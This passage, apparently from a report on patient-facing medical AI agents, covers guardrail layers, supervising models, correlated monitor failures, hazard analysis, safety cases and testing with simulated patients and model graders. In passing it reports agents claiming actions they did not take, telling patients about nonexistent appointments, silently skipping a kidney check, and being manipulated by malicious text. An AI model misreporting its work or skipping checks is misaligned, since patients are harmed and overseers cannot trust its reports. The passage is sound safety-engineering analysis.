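An agent can easily be confident and wrong when the patient's record is wrong or incomplete. Auger and Scott suspect that models treat missing information as a sign that a symptom is absent. If an agent does this, its confidence rests partly on assumed facts, and nothing prompts it to hand the case over.

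The models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave almost every leading diagnosis a 4 or 5, which makes it hard to pick out the least certain fifth. The ratings carried some information, since the models abandoned diagnoses rated 5 less often than those rated lower. But when the patient simply disagreed, MedGemma-27B still dropped 26.7% of its top-rated diagnoses and Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5%. These figures measure whether a model keeps its diagnosis, not whether the diagnosis is right. On the NHS records, where a clinician judged the answers, Normand and colleagues list overconfidence in uncertain situations among the five main patterns of failure.

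When an agent decides which cases to refer to a clinician, it should weigh the harm of each possible mistake, as in triage, as well as its confidence in the top diagnosis, even if that confidence is reliable. A patient whose calf pain has a 90% chance of being a strain and a 10% chance of being a blood clot may need a clinician more urgently than one whose rash is equally likely to be either of two harmless conditions.

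Each handover also needs a clinician who can respond in time. At 10,000 consultations a day, handing over a fifth gives clinicians 2,000 extra cases, and a patient with a dangerous illness has no recommendation to follow while waiting for one of them.

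## Software checks and limits on what the agent may do

Once an agent can read records, order tests, send prescriptions and schedule follow-up, its mistakes take effect unless something stops them.

### Errors along the chain

Suppose an agent treats simple urinary infections and each case takes twelve steps, from confirming who the patient is to booking a follow-up message. If each step goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all twelve go right is

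0.99^12 ≈ 89%

About 11 in 100 patients would have an error somewhere in their care. For 99% of patients to have error-free care, each step would have to be correct about 99.92% of the time. A check after every step that caught nine in ten errors would bring the share of patients with error-free care to 98.8%. Many of the errors would be harmless, but one error can cause others. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic hospitals, warns that each program in a chain treats the previous program's output as authoritative.

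The guide also warns about stale data. If an agent reads a patient's medicine list at nine and a hospital doctor stops one of the drugs at ten, the agent may still renew that drug at eleven. The agent can also mistake one patient for another. If a couple share a phone, it may open the husband's record while talking to his wife. Some actions are also irreversible. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription only until someone collects it, and after that the patient may already have swallowed a tablet.

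*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, gives an agent 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, video visits and patient profiles, and a language model plays the patient. The researchers ran ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios. The weakest models often reported actions they hadn't taken. The strongest failed on clinical safety and tool handling in only 1–3% of cases, for example because they relied on tool results without verifying them.

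Triage was much worse, with pass rates from 32% to 88%. Agents often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms, so a patient with a worrying symptom could get the appointment she asked for even though it was a week too late. A panel of language models scored the agents, and 79–93% of its ratings matched clinicians' ratings or were adjacent to them. All ten models ran inside the same basic agent software, so the results give little evidence of how much a more elaborate set of checks would help.

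### A layered design

The table lists such checks for the urinary-infection agent. The design is illustrative, but real systems use most of its parts.

| Layer | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and record check | Login, date of birth, medical record | Whether the record is current and belongs to this patient | The record, with a date for each fact |
| Red-flag rules | Answers to fixed questions | Whether any answer calls for urgent care | Urgent advice, or the case |
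| Conversing model | The record and the conversation | What else to ask and what to propose | Findings and a proposed plan |
| Supervising model | The conversation, findings and plan | Whether the plan fits the facts | Approval or an objection |
| Drug list, dose and interaction checks | The proposed drug and the facts that affect its safety | Whether the agent may prescribe it at that dose | A valid order, or a refusal |
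| Hard stops | The results of every earlier layer | Whether any forbidden condition applies | The order to the pharmacy, or the case to a clinician |
| Hand-over | The case and the reason for stopping | Who should take it and how soon | The full record to the clinician, interim advice to the patient |
| Follow-up check | Pharmacy data and the patient's replies | Whether the treatment happened and worked | A closed case, or an alert |

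A red-flag rule is ordinary code, so the same answers always produce the same result. For this agent, one rule might require same-day care for fever, vomiting or pain in the side, because the infection may have reached the kidneys. If the rules use ten findings, each of which can be present, absent or not asked about, there are 59,049 combinations, and a computer can test them all. The rules should run again whenever the patient adds something.

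Rule-based checks depend on the patient's answers, and the conversing model may record "no fever" without asking. It is safer to collect the critical answers with buttons or a fixed form, and to treat "not asked" as a reason to stop. CareGuardAI, by Nasarian and colleagues, does something similar. Before the main model writes anything, a small model and keyword rules check for risks such as pregnancy, ask multiple-choice questions if information is missing, and select prewritten instructions such as "do not prescribe". Jayaraman and colleagues recommend mandatory checklists for the conversation, and escalation triggers that testers have deliberately tried to defeat. But rules cover only the combinations their designers thought of, and each new rule sends more people to a doctor needlessly.

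The model that talks to the patient should be able to propose a prescription but not send one. Telling it never to prescribe opioids makes a mistake less likely, but if it has no access to the pharmacy, it can't send the order. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Medical-record systems can enforce it by letting an agent read only laboratory results and diagnoses, for example. Malicious text in a message or document can also manipulate an agent, which is another reason to put the limits in software that the conversation can't change.

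The supervising model needs to see the whole conversation, because the plan alone may not reveal an omission. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews refills, asks fewer questions and silently skips a kidney check.

The next layer looks up fixed rules rather than relying on judgment. The agent might be limited to a list of three antibiotics, each with a fixed dose and duration. If the model proposes nitrofurantoin, the software checks it against the patient's kidney function, stage of pregnancy, allergies and other medicines. The software should treat a kidney result from three years ago as missing.

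A hard stop is a fixed condition under which the agent must stop and hand the case to a clinician. Here the conditions could include pregnancy, a drug that is not on the list, a problem flagged by the supervising model, or no reply from the interaction checker. Without the last condition, a failed check would look the same as one that found nothing. Neither the patient nor the conversing model should be able to override a hard stop. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* also calls for a regularly tested circuit breaker, which pauses the whole agent when it behaves abnormally. The guide requires a clinician to approve every order and every change to a medicine list. Doctronic's agreement with Utah would eventually fall short of this requirement.

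Hand-over can also fail. An agent may tell a patient that a nurse will call when no nurse has received the case, so the software should wait for a clinician to accept it and alert someone else if nobody does. The follow-up check covers the time after the order, when somebody needs to know if the woman never collected her antibiotic or still has pain two days later. If she doesn't reply, there should be another attempt to reach her, since people who are getting worse may not answer messages.

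### Polaris

Hippocratic AI, an American company whose agents phone patients, published an early design of this kind in *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024). A primary model talks to the patient while a group of specialist models follows the call. One specialist checks medicines, another checks laboratory values, and another checks whether a human should step in. Ordinary code passes structured messages between the models. The system handled tasks such as reviewing medicines after a hospital stay, and did not diagnose.

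The primary model has to wait for some specialists to answer. Others work in the background to keep the conversation moving, so their advice arrives a turn later. A late correction is usually good enough if the agent is only talking, but not if it has already sent a prescription. The company also reported that specialists raised false alarms and could give the primary model conflicting tasks.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with more than thirty supervising models. The software checks certain conditions before each action and checks the result afterwards, and patients must confirm critical details such as the names of their medicines. In thousands of audited scheduling interactions, the agent told patients about nonexistent appointments in 0.49% of cases. A checker that compared the agent's claims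 with the scheduling system cut this to 0.13%. According to the company, later checks caught the rest within minutes, in time for staff to call the patients back.

The company also reports medication errors of 3.1% for the main model alone and 0.01% for the full system. If these figures are right, the additional models prevent more than 99% of the main model's errors. This claim is harder to verify than the one about appointments, which can be checked against a scheduling system. Reviewers have to judge whether the agent should have treated a patient's dizziness as a warning sign, so the error rate depends on what they noticed. All the figures come from the company that sells the product, and they can't be carried over to an agent that diagnoses and prescribes.

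### Tiered oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) copies the hierarchy of a hospital. It gives language models roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and sorts them into three tiers. Each model reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether to escalate. One vote to escalate is enough to send the case to a higher tier, which can refuse it and send it back.

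The system outperformed the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. Removing the lowest tier hurt performance the most, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because the higher tiers mostly receive cases that the lowest tier escalates. Requests for human review often came from models that were highly confident but rated the risk as high or critical, so the system did not rely on low confidence alone to find dangerous cases.

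The benchmarks are very different from a consultation. "Medical Triage" tests whether a model allocates scarce resources according to a specified ethical outlook, so the system's 62% score does not measure how many emergencies it would catch. In a separate study with clinicians, feedback from human experts raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

### ADVOCATE

ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, has the most ambitious plan. It announced its ADVOCATE programme on 13 January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The programme aims to produce an agent, authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that looks after people with heart failure or a past heart attack. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the agent should be able to change medicines and appointments autonomously. A separate supervisory agent will monitor it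 once it is in use.

ARPA-H has since chosen three teams to build patient-facing agents. In Updoc's design, a language model talks to the patient, and rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before the software carries it out. This limits the harm a persuasive but mistaken model can do, provided that the findings given to the rules are correct.

Stanford University is building the supervisor, which works in three stages, each using more resources than the last. A filter looks for unusual cases, fixed rules screen for known problems, and an auditing agent researches individual claims and writes out its reasons. This keeps resource use manageable because the auditing agent doesn't have to examine everything. However, an emergency can look ordinary if its key symptom is missing from the record, and the filter may never pass it on to the auditing agent.

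Having a different team build the supervisor is sensible, as is ARPA-H's decision to hire the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as outside evaluator. The teams building the agents have 24 months from the award of their contracts to apply to the FDA. There is no evidence yet that ADVOCATE's design works.

### When checks fail together

Suppose one check misses 5% of emergencies and another misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of emergencies. Now suppose that 100 of every 1,000 emergencies are atypical, and that both checks struggle with those:

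| | 100 atypical emergencies | 900 typical emergencies | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first check | 50 | 0 | 50 (5%) |
| Missed by the second check | 80 | 120 | 200 (20%) |
| Missed by both | 40 | 0 | 40 (4%) |

Each check performs exactly as well overall as before, but together they miss four times as many emergencies. The calculation should use the second check's miss rate among the cases that the first check missed:

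joint miss rate = 5% × 80% = 4%

Adding the second check reduces the misses only from 50 to 40, and it also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, independently of the other, the share of harmless cases sent to a clinician rises from 10% to 19%.

Language models do tend to fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and the researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

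effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Using models from different companies barely helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine models, which were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of older models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. None of these tests involved patients, so the correlations can't be used as estimates for a medical system, but they make it unsafe to assume that models in one would err independently.

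A supervising model can still help. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models gave better medical advice than general-purpose models did alone. But the gain depends on how the models work together. In the tiered-oversight experiments, a majority vote scored 85.2% on multiple-choice health questions, while a single model scored 90.8%.

Adding weaker models, which make different mistakes, only partly solves the problem of judges making the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models made specifically for scoring and found that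 both kinds went wrong in the same places.

A more promising approach is to give the second check different information. Two models that read the same transcript will both miss a symptom that nobody asked about, however different the models are. A pharmacy record can reveal a medicine the patient forgot, and a standard question about fever can reveal a fever she didn't think worth mentioning.

Developers also need to measure directly how often both checks miss the same emergency, which takes many test cases. If the first check misses 5% of emergencies, a test with 1,000 emergencies leaves only about 50 for measuring how often the second check misses them too. If the test cases come from textbook descriptions, the first check may miss hardly any.

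## Hazard analysis and the safety case

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone. Developers need the results to choose sensible checks. The results also form the basis of the safety case.

### The steps of a hazard analysis

The team first writes down the agent's intended use. For example, the agent might advise adults with new indigestion, and a clinician must approve each plan before the patient sees it. The team then lists the agent's functions, such as asking questions, recording answers, judging urgency and recommending treatment, and works out how each could go wrong.

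Guidewords make this search less dependent on imagination. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, used a method called SHARD, which has five. Applied to the indigestion agent, they might give:

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something needed does not happen | The agent never asks about breathlessness |
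| Commission | Something unintended happens | It records an answer to a question it didn't ask |
| Early | It happens too soon | It recommends treatment before finishing the history |
| Late | It happens too late | It asks about breathlessness after telling her to take an antacid |
| Value | The content is wrong | It records severe pain as mild |

This is tedious, but it finds mistakes that are easy to overlook. Aftab used similar guidewords on a prototype that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. The guideword "other than" led to the case of a woman who gives her weight in pounds. She weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, and a system that reads the number as kilograms more than doubles her insulin. The agent has to state the unit when it asks her to confirm her weight, because she would say yes to "154".

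For each deviation, the team looks for causes and follows the effects as far as the patient. It rates the severity of the worst plausible outcome and the likelihood that it will happen. The NHS risk matrix that Aftab used turns the two ratings into a score:

| Severity | Very unlikely | Unlikely (low) | Medium likelihood | Likely (high) | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
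| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A risk scored 5 is unacceptable, and the team must reduce a risk scored 4. A risk scored 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. The team assigns controls, scores the hazard again and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

### The heartburn case

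A 58-year-old woman with diabetes tells the indigestion agent that she has had heartburn since last night. A heart attack can feel like heartburn, and people with diabetes are more likely than others to have one without the typical crushing chest pain, so breathlessness may be an important clue. The agent doesn't ask about it but records "no breathlessness" and drafts advice to take an antacid. A hurried reviewer sees no red flags in the note and approves it.

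The team could estimate how often this happens by multiplying along the chain. Suppose that 1% of patients like her are having a heart attack, that the agent skips the question for 10% of those, that it then records a false negative 30% of the time, and that reviewers approve 33% of the resulting plans:

1% × 10% × 30% × 33% ≈ 0.01%

That is one patient in 10,000. A service with 10,000 such consultations a month would send about one person a month to bed with a heart attack by this route alone. The hazard log, which is the team's running record of hazards, might then contain this entry:

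| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent is about to recommend home treatment for a possible heart attack |
| Deviations | Question omitted; negative finding invented; urgency too low; approval too early |
| Causes | The model treats heartburn as a stomach complaint; the note template has no "not asked" option; the reviewer sees only the summary |
| Possible harm | Late treatment, permanent heart damage or death |
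| Before new controls | Severity major, likelihood high, score 4 |
| With new controls | Severity major, likelihood low, score 3, provisional until the tests are complete |
| Decision | No release until the clinical safety officer has seen the test results and accepted the remaining risk |

The severity rating is debatable. One missed heart attack kills one person, but the same fault can recur with every patient who reports heartburn. If the team rated the severity as catastrophic for that reason, the score with controls would be 4 instead of 3, and the team would have to reduce the risk further.

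Each link in the chain needs its own control, and each control needs evidence that it works:

| Link | Control | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask | A fixed form asks about breathlessness, sweating and pain in the arm or jaw | Tests with many descriptions of heartburn, including misspelt and vague ones; counts of skipped forms in use |
| It records "no breathlessness" | The software accepts "absent" only with a link to the patient's answer, and otherwise records "not asked" | Attempts to save unsupported negatives; clinicians' comparison of records with transcripts |
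| It advises an antacid | A rule outside the model blocks home treatment if a red-flag answer is missing or the patient's history makes a heart attack plausible | Tests of every combination of answers; results on confirmed heart attacks, including some without breathlessness |
| The reviewer approves | The screen shows the patient's own words and any unanswered questions | A trial with planted errors, at the pace reviewers really work |

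The rule in the third row has to account for her age and diabetes because she could truthfully answer "no" when asked about breathlessness and still be having a heart attack.

The first and third controls could also fail together. If a model decides which complaints count as heartburn, and the patient writes that last night's curry isn't agreeing with her, the software may neither show the form nor apply the rule. Showing the form to every patient would remove this weakness but make each consultation longer. A stricter rule would send more patients to hospital needlessly, a hazard that needs its own entry in the log.

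### Building the safety case

The team uses a hazard log to record what it has considered, and a safety case to persuade someone else that this is enough. Engineers often draw the safety case's argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Boxes at the side give the context in which the claims hold.

For the indigestion agent, the main claim could be that it is acceptably safe for advising adults with new indigestion at one named clinic. The context would fix the software version, the language, the patients it excludes and the requirement for prior approval by a clinician. It would also define "acceptably safe", for example as missing no more emergencies than the clinic's nurse phone line does. The level below might look like this:

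| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Guideword analysis, past incidents, review by clinicians and patients | The people who built the agent also chose what to look for |
| The controls reduce each hazard enough | The tests in the heartburn case | Several controls depend on the agent recognising the complaint |
| Reviewers catch the serious errors that remain | The trial with planted errors | Volunteers who know they are in a trial read more carefully |
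| The remaining risk is no worse than in present care | A comparison with the nurse phone line | Nobody has counted the heart attacks that the phone line misses |
| The first four claims stay true after release | Repeat tests after every update, audits of conversations | The model's supplier may change it without telling the clinic |

Each doubt calls for more evidence, a better control or a narrower claim. For instance, the clinic could exclude anyone over 50 with diabetes. The woman with heartburn would then go straight to a nurse, if the agent finds out about her diabetes.

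The evidence can also be poor. For example, a perfect test result shows little if the developer tuned the agent on the same cases. Aftab therefore adds confidence arguments, which are separate from the main argument and explain why a reader should trust its evidence.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose widening the argument to include privacy, equity and their trade-offs with safety. Equity matters for the indigestion agent because a low overall rate of missed emergencies could hide a much higher rate among patients who describe their symptoms in a second language.

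### A published safety case

Public safety cases for medical agents are rare. Aftab's thesis contains one for Hinata, the pseudonym of a voice agent that phones NHS patients after cataract surgery. Hinata asks about five symptoms, including pain and flashing lights, and decides whether the patient should return to hospital. It sorts each reply into one of a fixed set of meanings and is not built on a large language model, so it is much easier to analyse than the agents in use today.

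The worst of the four hazards is failing to refer a patient with a complication such as a detached retina, which can cause permanent loss of sight. Aftab traces this hazard to the misunderstanding of a patient's reply, and that misunderstanding to gaps in the training data, and sets a requirement at each stage. For example, the training data must contain at least 20 different ways of describing each symptom. A reader can follow the argument from the hazard to the data requirement and dispute any step, which a benchmark score does not allow.

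Two steps in the safety argument are open to dispute. The first is the requirement that the model recognise at least 90% of replies that mention a critical symptom. It could miss one in ten and still meet this requirement, so later safeguards, such as repeating the key questions and reading back a summary, have to catch the rest. The second is the reliance on mandatory human review. Reviewers check a call only if the system is uncertain or the call is part of a routine sample, so they will not notice when Hinata is confidently wrong in a call outside the sample.

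The scoring is also imprecise. For a missed referral, Aftab multiplies a severity of 4 by a likelihood of 2 to get 8, but the matrix gives that combination a 3. The mistake doesn't change the risk category here, because both scores are "undesirable".

Ufonia, a British company whose agent Dora phones patients, does not appear to have published a safety case for Dora. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues) reports interim findings from related work on an argument that using Dora is ethically acceptable. Ufonia's Jared Joselowitz describes the company's safety testing in *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026). Ufonia staff and York researchers also used SHARD to derive 40 hazardous scenarios for *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing agents that take medical histories.

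### The standards in use

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition in 2019 and confirmed it in 2025 (ISO, 2019). The standard sets out a process much like the one above. Manufacturers must define objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify what level is acceptable, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different numbers of missed heart attacks.

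RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the 2019 edition also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition matters for any system that accepts free text. A patient using an agent to renew prescriptions will eventually mention chest pain, and the developer can't dismiss that as outside the intended use.

England has two further standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, surgeries and other organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical risk assessment, and DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer. The division makes sense because a manufacturer can test whether the form about breathlessness appears, but only the clinic knows how many cases its reviewers must review in an hour. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management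 standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. Under NHS England's guidance, a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971 must still follow DCB0129 where it applies.

According to the review, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current clinical risk management standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with them, although NHS England's advice to developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as legally required. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions of the standards to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

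Both standards predate today's language models. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory but found gaps in their coverage of AI, interactions between complex systems and monitoring after release. They also thought enforcement was too weak. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

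The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the machine-learned part of a system. It starts from the model's safety requirements, which come from the hazard analysis, then covers training data, training, testing and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined whether AMLAS suits healthcare. They found it fit for purpose, according to the University of York, and recommended extra guidance for healthcare. Two of the six reviewers were affiliated with York.

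AMLAS is harder to apply to an agent built on another company's language model. Hinata's developers could count their 20 phrases per symptom, but a start-up that rents a model from OpenAI or Google can't inspect the model's training data. The start-up has to rely much more on testing and on limits outside the model.

### The 2026 consensus framework

Most of these standards are about process. The framework by Jayaraman and colleagues is more specific to agents that talk to patients. Its 15 authors belong to a voice AI taskforce of experts from industry, universities and clinical informatics. They worked through five examples of agents in use, looked for risks that recurred, and agreed on ways to reduce them:

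| Source of risk | What the framework requires |
|---|---|
| Agent | Checks on transcription, answers based on trusted knowledge, conversation checklists, tests for demographic bias, escalation triggers that survive deliberate attack |
| Data | Secure identity checks, high-quality data, common technical standards, strict governance |
| Patient | Equal access, a check that the service suits the patient, a clear route to more urgent help |
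| Clinician | Alerts in order of priority, defined liability, outputs that fit the clinic's workflow, authority to override the agent |

A hospital could use this as a list of questions for a vendor. The conversation checklist would address the first failure in the heartburn case. But agreement among experts is not evidence that the measures work, and some of the experts have an interest in the outcome. In *Why I joined Infinitus*, one author, the surgeon Erin Palm, describes her job overseeing safety guardrails at the company, which sells voice agents. Infinitus advertises a risk framework for voice AI on its *Clinical evidence* page as "our taskforce's first paper", which is probably this one.

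The requirement for override authority is also hard to meet when an agent acts without prior review, because the patient may take a drug before anyone can override the decision.

A second framework, the AI Care Standard for Patient Communication, comes from a national collaboration led by MedStar Health's research institute. It is also meant to help health systems evaluate patient-facing tools before adopting them.

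### Objections and replies

The people who write a safety case usually want the product released, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved in the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

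Aftab's evaluation of the Hinata case offers little protection against this. He interviewed one person who had helped design the system and two clinicians who knew the follow-up service, but no patients. All three agreed that the hazards were realistic. The medical director liked having a "governance wrapper" to show the board, but an unsound safety case could serve that purpose too.

A better check would be to pay outsiders to try to refute the argument, and to show them the failed tests as well as the successful ones. Finding outsiders may be difficult, since much of the research comes from one group. The York professor Ibrahim Habli supervised Aftab's thesis and co-wrote the AMLAS review, *MATRIX* and the ethics study of Dora.

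Developers can also record their doubts in the safety case. For the insulin prototype, Aftab marks one claim as unsupported because the system could still confidently misread a number and calculate a plausible but wrong dose. Recording this gap protects patients only if someone has the authority to delay the release because of it.

A hazard analysis doesn't need to list everything a language model might write, which answers another objection, that nobody could make such a list. "The agent recommends home treatment for a possible heart attack" covers every wording of that advice, and a rule that blocks the recommendation works whatever the model writes. This answer is convincing for agents that choose from a few actions, but much weaker for free-text advice, where a model can send a patient to hospital and add dangerous instructions for the meantime, as two models did in Cai and colleagues'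 urology test. Aftab leaves extending his method to large language models for future work.

The likelihoods are often guesses. Developers and clinicians set Hinata's by consensus in a workshop. In the heartburn case, if each of the four percentages were three times too low, the true rate would be about 1 in 125 instead of 1 in 10,000. If each were three times too high, it would be about 1 in 800,000. The matrix replaces this range with a single word such as "low".

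The team can improve the estimate without waiting for heart attacks by measuring the links separately. Suppose an audit of 2,000 heartburn conversations finds that the agent skipped the question about breathlessness in 440, or 22% instead of the assumed 10%. If the same rate applies to patients having a heart attack, the estimated risk rises to 2.2 in 10,000. The team should decide before release what rate would make it withdraw the agent, because a high rate will be much easier to explain away once thousands of people are using the service.

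## Testing with simulated patients and automated graders

The developer of the indigestion agent needs thousands of conversations about heartburn to measure how often the agent skips the question about breathlessness, but no patients use it before release. Developers therefore use one language model to simulate patients and another to grade the transcripts.

### The test loop

A tester starts with a scenario, such as a woman with diabetes whose apparent heartburn is a heart attack. She volunteers some facts, like the burning in her chest, but reveals others only if the agent asks, like getting breathless on the stairs. One language model receives all these facts and plays the patient. The agent under test sees only what the patient types. When the conversation ends, a third model, the grader, checks the transcript against a list of failures, such as "recommends home treatment without asking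 about breathlessness".

The grader needs the hidden facts too. If nobody mentions breathlessness, the transcript reads like an ordinary case of heartburn followed by sensible advice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for conversations about mental health and self-harm. Simulated users pressure the model over many turns, and the score is the share of its replies that comply with policy. Like a hallucination rate per sentence, a score per reply can make a model look more reliable than it is, because each conversation contains many replies and any of them could violate policy.

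### MATRIX

The tests in MATRIX, a framework from Ufonia and the University of York, come from a hazard analysis. Lim and colleagues listed 17 things a patient might do during history-taking, such as reporting a red flag, correcting the agent's summary or asking whether it is human. They then listed 28 behaviours they would expect from a safe agent and applied SHARD, a hazard analysis method, to each one, which produced 40 hazardous scenarios. For example, when a patient corrects the summary, the agent should accept the change and read the new version back. It fails if it refuses the correction or repeats the old answer. A failed test therefore shows which hazard occurred, unlike a low overall score.

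The researchers checked the simulated patient's realism in three steps. A human-factors specialist tested whether candidate models followed their scripts, then ranked 28 transcripts from the best candidates by how realistic the patient seemed. Llama-3.3-70B did best. Finally, 13 members of the public compared four pairs of excerpts, each with one real patient and one simulated patient, without knowing which was which. In three of the four pairs, most participants thought the simulated patient was more realistic.

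This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the workshop measured how well the simulation matched people's idea of a patient. In one pair, the real patient explained exactly when and how they took a weekly tablet, while the simulated patient was unsure. One participant remarked that few people would be as specific as the real patient was. The workshop couldn't show whether simulated patients leave out the same facts as real ones. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients got much better results than people did.

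To test the grader, Lim and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write 80 safe conversations across ten specialties, then rewrite each one twice with a hazard in it. Ten British clinicians judged 24 transcripts each, and six models judged all 240. In the table, sensitivity is the share of hazardous conversations the grader flagged, and specificity is the share of safe ones it passed.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
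|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 95% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 95% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the clinicians, but they took the correct answers from the instructions o1 was given for writing the conversations. If o1 accidentally included a hazard in a conversation meant to be safe, a clinician who noticed it was marked wrong. Only one clinician judged each transcript, so the study can't show how often clinicians disagree. Hazards inserted on purpose may also be easier to spot than those an agent produces by itself.

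Five models then played the agent in 420 conversations each, with Llama as the patient and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama-3-70B 47% and Llama-3-8B 20%. All five are now old. The best and worst results by type of scenario, averaged over the five agents, were:

| What the patient does | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the agent is human | 81% |
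| Is unsure about a symptom or doesn't answer | 73% |
| Brings up politics or hateful topics | 72% |
| Reports an emergency unrelated to the call | 33% |
| Reports a red flag related to the call | 18% |

An agent failed if it falsely reassured the patient or if it gave emergency advice that its instructions didn't support, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance. The 18% therefore doesn't mean that the agents missed 82% of emergencies. A developer would need to count the two kinds of failure separately, because making the agent more cautious would reduce false reassurance but increase unsupported emergency advice.

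Gemini's five-point lead over Claude is also doubtful, since Gemini was marking its own conversations.

### HealthBench and what an average hides

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has no simulated patient. It consists of 5,000 fixed health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote over 48,000 marking criteria. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a reply should not do, and a grader decides which criteria the reply meets:

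score = points earned ÷ all the positive points available

The documentation for a public version of the test, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for sending her to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information. A reply that does all four things but also invents a fact scores 14 out of 22, or 64%. That is higher than the 12 out of 22, or 55%, for an accurate reply that doesn't address her fear or send her to her doctor.

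Averaging over conversations can also hide poor performance in emergencies. Only 482 of the 5,000 conversations test emergency referrals, so if a model that scored 60% on everything dropped to 30% on those, its overall score would fall by less than three points.

OpenAI reports these scores, out of 100, for two of its recent models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
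| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria with strong agreement among physicians) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The scores include an adjustment for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the main test, a model loses about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI revised Astra's results on 22 September 2026 after discovering that it had misconfigured the tests.

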